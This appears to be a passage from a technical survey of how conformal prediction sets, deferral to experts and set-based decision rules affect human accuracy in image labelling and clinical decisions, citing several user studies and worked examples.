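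In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) gave 600 people a harder task with 1,000 possible labels. Each person labelled 16 photographs, 12 of which the researchers had corrupted with effects such as blur or snow. Average accuracy was 41% without help, 63% with the network's top label, 64% with its top ten and 66% with conformal sets. People with top-ten lists or sets took slightly longer than the others.

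The three kinds of help look almost equal on average, but they differed widely between types of image:

| Images | Average set size | Top label | Top ten | Conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, uncorrupted, smaller sets | 8 | 55.6% | 64.5% | 74.2% |
| Easy, corrupted | 17 | 89.6% | 85.7% | 79.5% |
| Hard, corrupted, smaller sets | 30 | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Hard, corrupted, larger sets | 91 | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

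People without help got 52.2% of the last group right, so sets of 91 labels gave them no advantage over searching the full list. Showing them the top label or the top ten lowered accuracy on that group, because these contained the right answer for only 10% and 20% of the images, respectively. For hard, uncorrupted images with larger sets, averaging about 52 labels, people using the sets were right 52.8% of the time, compared with 74.2% for the smaller sets. The images with larger sets may also have been harder to recognise, so set size may not explain the whole difference.

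The good results on hard, corrupted images depended on the sets still containing the right label 90% of the time. The conformal guarantee doesn't apply to corrupted images, and sets with lower coverage might have misled people as the short lists did. Participants also overvalued the sets, offering an average of $1.78 to use them for another round, although the sets had raised their earnings by only about $1.

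### Forbidding answers outside the set

A system can also require people to choose from the set. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) tested this in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, collecting 194,407 answers from 2,751 people who sorted noisy photographs into 16 categories. On their own, people were right 76.0% of the time and the network 84.8%. A strict version of the system allowed only labels in the set, and a lenient version added the option "Other". People were more accurate with the strict version at every competitive error rate. "Other" can help only when the set omits the true label and the person notices, and it also lets people reject sets that contain the true label.

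The best error rate for such a system depends on its users, so the researchers learn it from users' answers. With 120 calibration images, there are at most 120 thresholds to compare. The method assumes that someone who picks the true label from a set would also have picked it from any smaller set containing it. One answer then gives information about many thresholds, so about seven well-chosen trials can replace 120. Nobody can test this assumption directly, because a person can't answer the same question afresh with two different sets. The data support a weaker version, since people were on average more accurate with smaller sets that contained the true label, except on very easy images.

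Requiring people to choose from the set will sometimes prevent a right answer. If a patient has C and the set is {A, B}, a doctor who would have recognised C can't report it. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, use conformal risk control to limit how often this happens. If the sets miss the true label for 10% of patients, and the doctor alone would have been right about 60% of those, the system causes this harm for 6% of patients, even if it raises average accuracy. Larger sets reduce the harm but narrow the choice less. The researchers found a trade-off between harm and accuracy in data from two studies with human participants.

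### Lists of options for doctors

In these experiments, members of the public did tasks that need no training. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) tested 228 critical care physicians on complex cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The physicians chose a combination of fluids and blood-pressure-raising drugs, and five experts had rated every possible choice in advance.

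| Advice | Best treatment chosen | If physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

None of the three kinds of advice differed significantly from no advice, and the only significant difference was between showing one recommendation and showing options to avoid. Physicians who saw a poor recommendation often chose a similar treatment instead, which tended to be better. Those who saw several options picked a listed one more often than unaided physicians did, whether or not the list was good. One participant found it "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence".

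The result is evidence against the assumption that giving people a choice of options makes them think more independently, which was one reason for testing the lists. It doesn't show that conformal sets would fail with doctors, because the lists contained the treatments with the lowest predicted mortality and had no coverage guarantee.

### When to hand a case to an expert

A refusal usually passes the case to a person, and it improves the outcome only if that person does better on it than the classifier would have. Let q(x) be the probability that a specialist is right about input x, and p_max(x) the probability that the classifier's top label is right. The system should hand over the case when

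q(x) − p_max(x) > c,

where c is the cost of the specialist's time relative to the cost of an error. For a specialist who is never wrong, q(x) = 1 and this becomes Chow's rule.

Suppose a specialist has the following accuracy on the clinic's four equally common groups of images:

| Classifier | Specialist | Errors prevented per 100 hand-overs |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 95% | −3 |
| 90% | 93% | 3 |
| 74% | 90% | 16 |
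| 50% | 45% | −5 |

The classifier alone is right for 78% of images. If it hands specialists the quarter it is least confident about, which includes the running example, accuracy falls to 76.75%. Handing over the third group instead raises accuracy to 82% and takes the same amount of specialist time.

The last row is realistic because the same inputs are often difficult for both people and networks, as in Cino and colleagues' study of skin photographs. Cresswell and colleagues also found that people working without help were less accurate on inputs for which the network produced larger sets.

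The specialist's workload affects the choice too. Handing over the second group as well raises accuracy to 82.75% but doubles the number of readings. Out of 1,000 images, the 250 readings for the third group prevent 40 errors, while the 250 for the second prevent 7 or 8. If preventing one error doesn't justify about 33 readings, the second group should stay with the classifier.

To apply the rule, the system has to estimate q(x), usually from the specialist's earlier answers. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, question a common assumption behind such estimates, that people who learn that a system has declined to answer will decide as they would without any system. They asked 259 clinicians to treat patients with acute respiratory failure, described in an online survey. Each patient could have pneumonia,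 heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination, and the system gave a separate prediction for each. In one group, it replaced its wrong predictions with the message that it "defers to you". The results cover only the predictions that the system withheld or should have withheld:

| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment decisions that were right | 62% | 50% | 55% |
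| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions brought unneeded treatments back to their usual level but did not reduce missed treatments. The difference in accuracy between 55% and 62% could be due to chance, but the rise in missed treatments was statistically significant. The researchers suggest that clinicians may have read a refusal as a sign that the condition was absent, even though everyone in that group had confirmed that it did not mean this. A real system could not choose its refusals this well, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to withhold every wrong prediction, and only about 11% of the withheld predictions were right.

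The share of missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used a decision support tool and by 2 points among those who had. Training might help, but the researchers did not test this difference for significance, and the experienced clinicians were also older and more often physicians. In the clinic example, a similar seven-point drop in the specialist's accuracy after a refusal would reduce the benefit of handing over the third group from 16 points to 9.

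A classifier may also refuse more often for some groups of patients than for others. Suppose it refuses 10% of images from a group that makes up 80% of patients, and 50% of images from everyone else. The overall refusal rate is 18%, and the smaller group accounts for 10 of those 18 points. Its patients wait for a specialist more often. If each refusal raised the chance of missing a needed treatment by 11 percentage points, as in Jabbour and colleagues' study, refusals would add 5.5 missed treatments per 100 needed in the smaller group and 1.1 in the larger. A hospital would see this only if it recorded refusals and final decisions separately for each group. These records could also help it detect a form of abuse that Rabanser demonstrated, in which an operator creates such a pattern on purpose.

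### Choosing the action with the best worst outcome

An automated system can act on a set without a person. Kiyani and colleagues proposed a rule for this in 2025, which Zheng and Jin (2026), in *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions*, restate and extend. For each action, the system finds the worst outcome that any label in the set would lead to. It then takes the action whose worst outcome is best:

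choose a to maximise min u(a, y), with y running over the labels in the set,

where u(a, y) is the value of action a when the true label is y.

Suppose that in the running example C is a cancer, and that treating the patient for A or B would dangerously delay its treatment. A biopsy identifies every condition but is unpleasant and takes time. The values below are invented for illustration:

| Action | If A | If B | If C | If D or E | Worst in {A, B} | Worst in {A, B, C} | Expected value |
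|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat for A | 100 | 60 | −400 | 60 | **60** | −400 | 25 |
| Treat for B | 50 | 100 | −400 | 50 | 50 | −400 | 11 |
| Biopsy first | 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 | **55** | **55** |

The system treats the patient for A if it uses the conformal set for a 20% error rate, {A, B}, but orders a biopsy if it uses the set for a 10% error rate, {A, B, C}. C is cancer and has a probability of 12% in both cases, but this probability affects the decision only when C is in the set. If the cancer were E, which has a probability of 3%, neither set would include it.

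Once a label is in the set, its probability no longer matters. If missing C had a value of 0 instead of −400, the rule would still order a biopsy for {A, B, C}, although treating for A would then have an expected value of 73. The rule suits people who want protection from bad outcomes more than a good average. It guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − α averaged over patients, the outcome will be at least as good as the chosen action's worst outcome across the labels in the set. According to Zheng and Jin, Kiyani and colleagues proved that a user who wants the highest guaranteed value of this kind loses nothing by relying on well-designed sets. Calibrated probabilities are a better basis for decisions if the user wants the best average.

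*Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) also accounts for the chance that the set omits the true label. Its method chooses the action with the lowest expected loss under the worst distribution that the coverage guarantee permits. If 80% coverage held for this patient, up to 20% of the probability could be on labels outside {A, B}. Treating for A could then have an expected value as low as 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × (−400) = −32, so the biopsy would be the safer choice even though C isn't in the set.

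Zheng and Jin extend the original rule to actions that change the outcome, such as medical treatments. The system needs a separate set of possible outcomes for each treatment. A set that wrongly omits a bad outcome makes its treatment look better, so the rule may tend to choose treatments whose sets are wrong. With two treatments whose sets each have 90% coverage, the set for the chosen treatment can miss the outcome up to 20% of the time. Zheng and Jin therefore calibrate the sets for the treatment that the rule will choose. In simulations and on data from an email marketing experiment, this gave better outcomes than existing methods and kept the guaranteed coverage.

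### Error levels in medical studies

*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that a gap remains between progress on conformal methods and their practical impact. Three recent medical studies show how researchers choose error levels and what they count as success. All three used existing data, so they measured what the sets contained but not patient outcomes.

*Risk-Sensitive Conformal Prediction for Catheter Placement Detection in Chest X-rays* (2025) allows a 1% error rate for critical findings and 10% for the rest. This protects serious findings more than a single error rate would, and the cancer in the running example needs the same extra protection. The system checks each finding separately and returns "present", "absent", both or neither. In one example, it ruled out abnormal and borderline positions for a breathing tube but returned an empty set for a normal position, which the paper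 treats as a signal that a clinician should look at the image.

*Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026) classified cancers from several kinds of patient data. When the model's top label was wrong, the conformal set still contained the right one 79.7% of the time. For one breast cancer patient, the set had three labels that differed on HER2, a protein that affects the choice of treatment. This difference pointed to a further laboratory test. The paper says the sets "rescued" these cases, but that is true only if the reader always picks the right label from the set. In Zhang and colleagues' study, participants were right about 66% of the time, even though the sets they saw contained the right label for about 95% of the images.

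*Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) builds sets and recommended actions that aim to avoid severe errors, then tests whether the data support a limit on how often such errors occur. If they don't, the system only reports the errors observed. It could certify an overall limit of 5% in two of three imaging settings, COVID-19 and skin lesions. It couldn't certify a 1% limit in any of them, because there were too few severe cases to do so even if the system had made no errors. For a single claim at 95% confidence, certifying a 5% limit requires 59 severe cases without an error, and a 1% limit requires 299. Testing several claims at once requires more cases.

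### What regulators and guidelines ask for

Medical software that uses machine learning can count as a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration regulates such software in the United States, and the Medical Device Regulation covers it in the European Union. Kladny and colleagues report that regulators in both places rely on standards and guidance that stress continuous monitoring, transparency and interpretable outputs. FUTURE-AI, an expert consensus guideline for healthcare, more specifically recommends calibrated uncertainty outputs as part of making a system traceable. It is not legally binding.

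Conformal sets can reach their coverage target even when the probabilities are badly calibrated, so reporting coverage alone does not show that a system meets the FUTURE-AI recommendation. Kladny and colleagues suggest using calibrated outputs to decide between immediate action, further tests and monitoring, which requires a probability for each patient. They also want developers to explain to clinicians and regulators what a coverage guarantee means in practice, including how much it depends on the size of the calibration set.

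Jabbour and colleagues note that some researchers describe deferral to clinicians as a "first-class safety mechanism". They argue against treating it as safe by default and recommend testing it in each setting where people will use it. The errors that deferral failed to reduce were missed treatments, which may do more harm than unnecessary ones in respiratory failure. An evaluation of only the system's own mistakes would have counted every withheld wrong prediction as a success.
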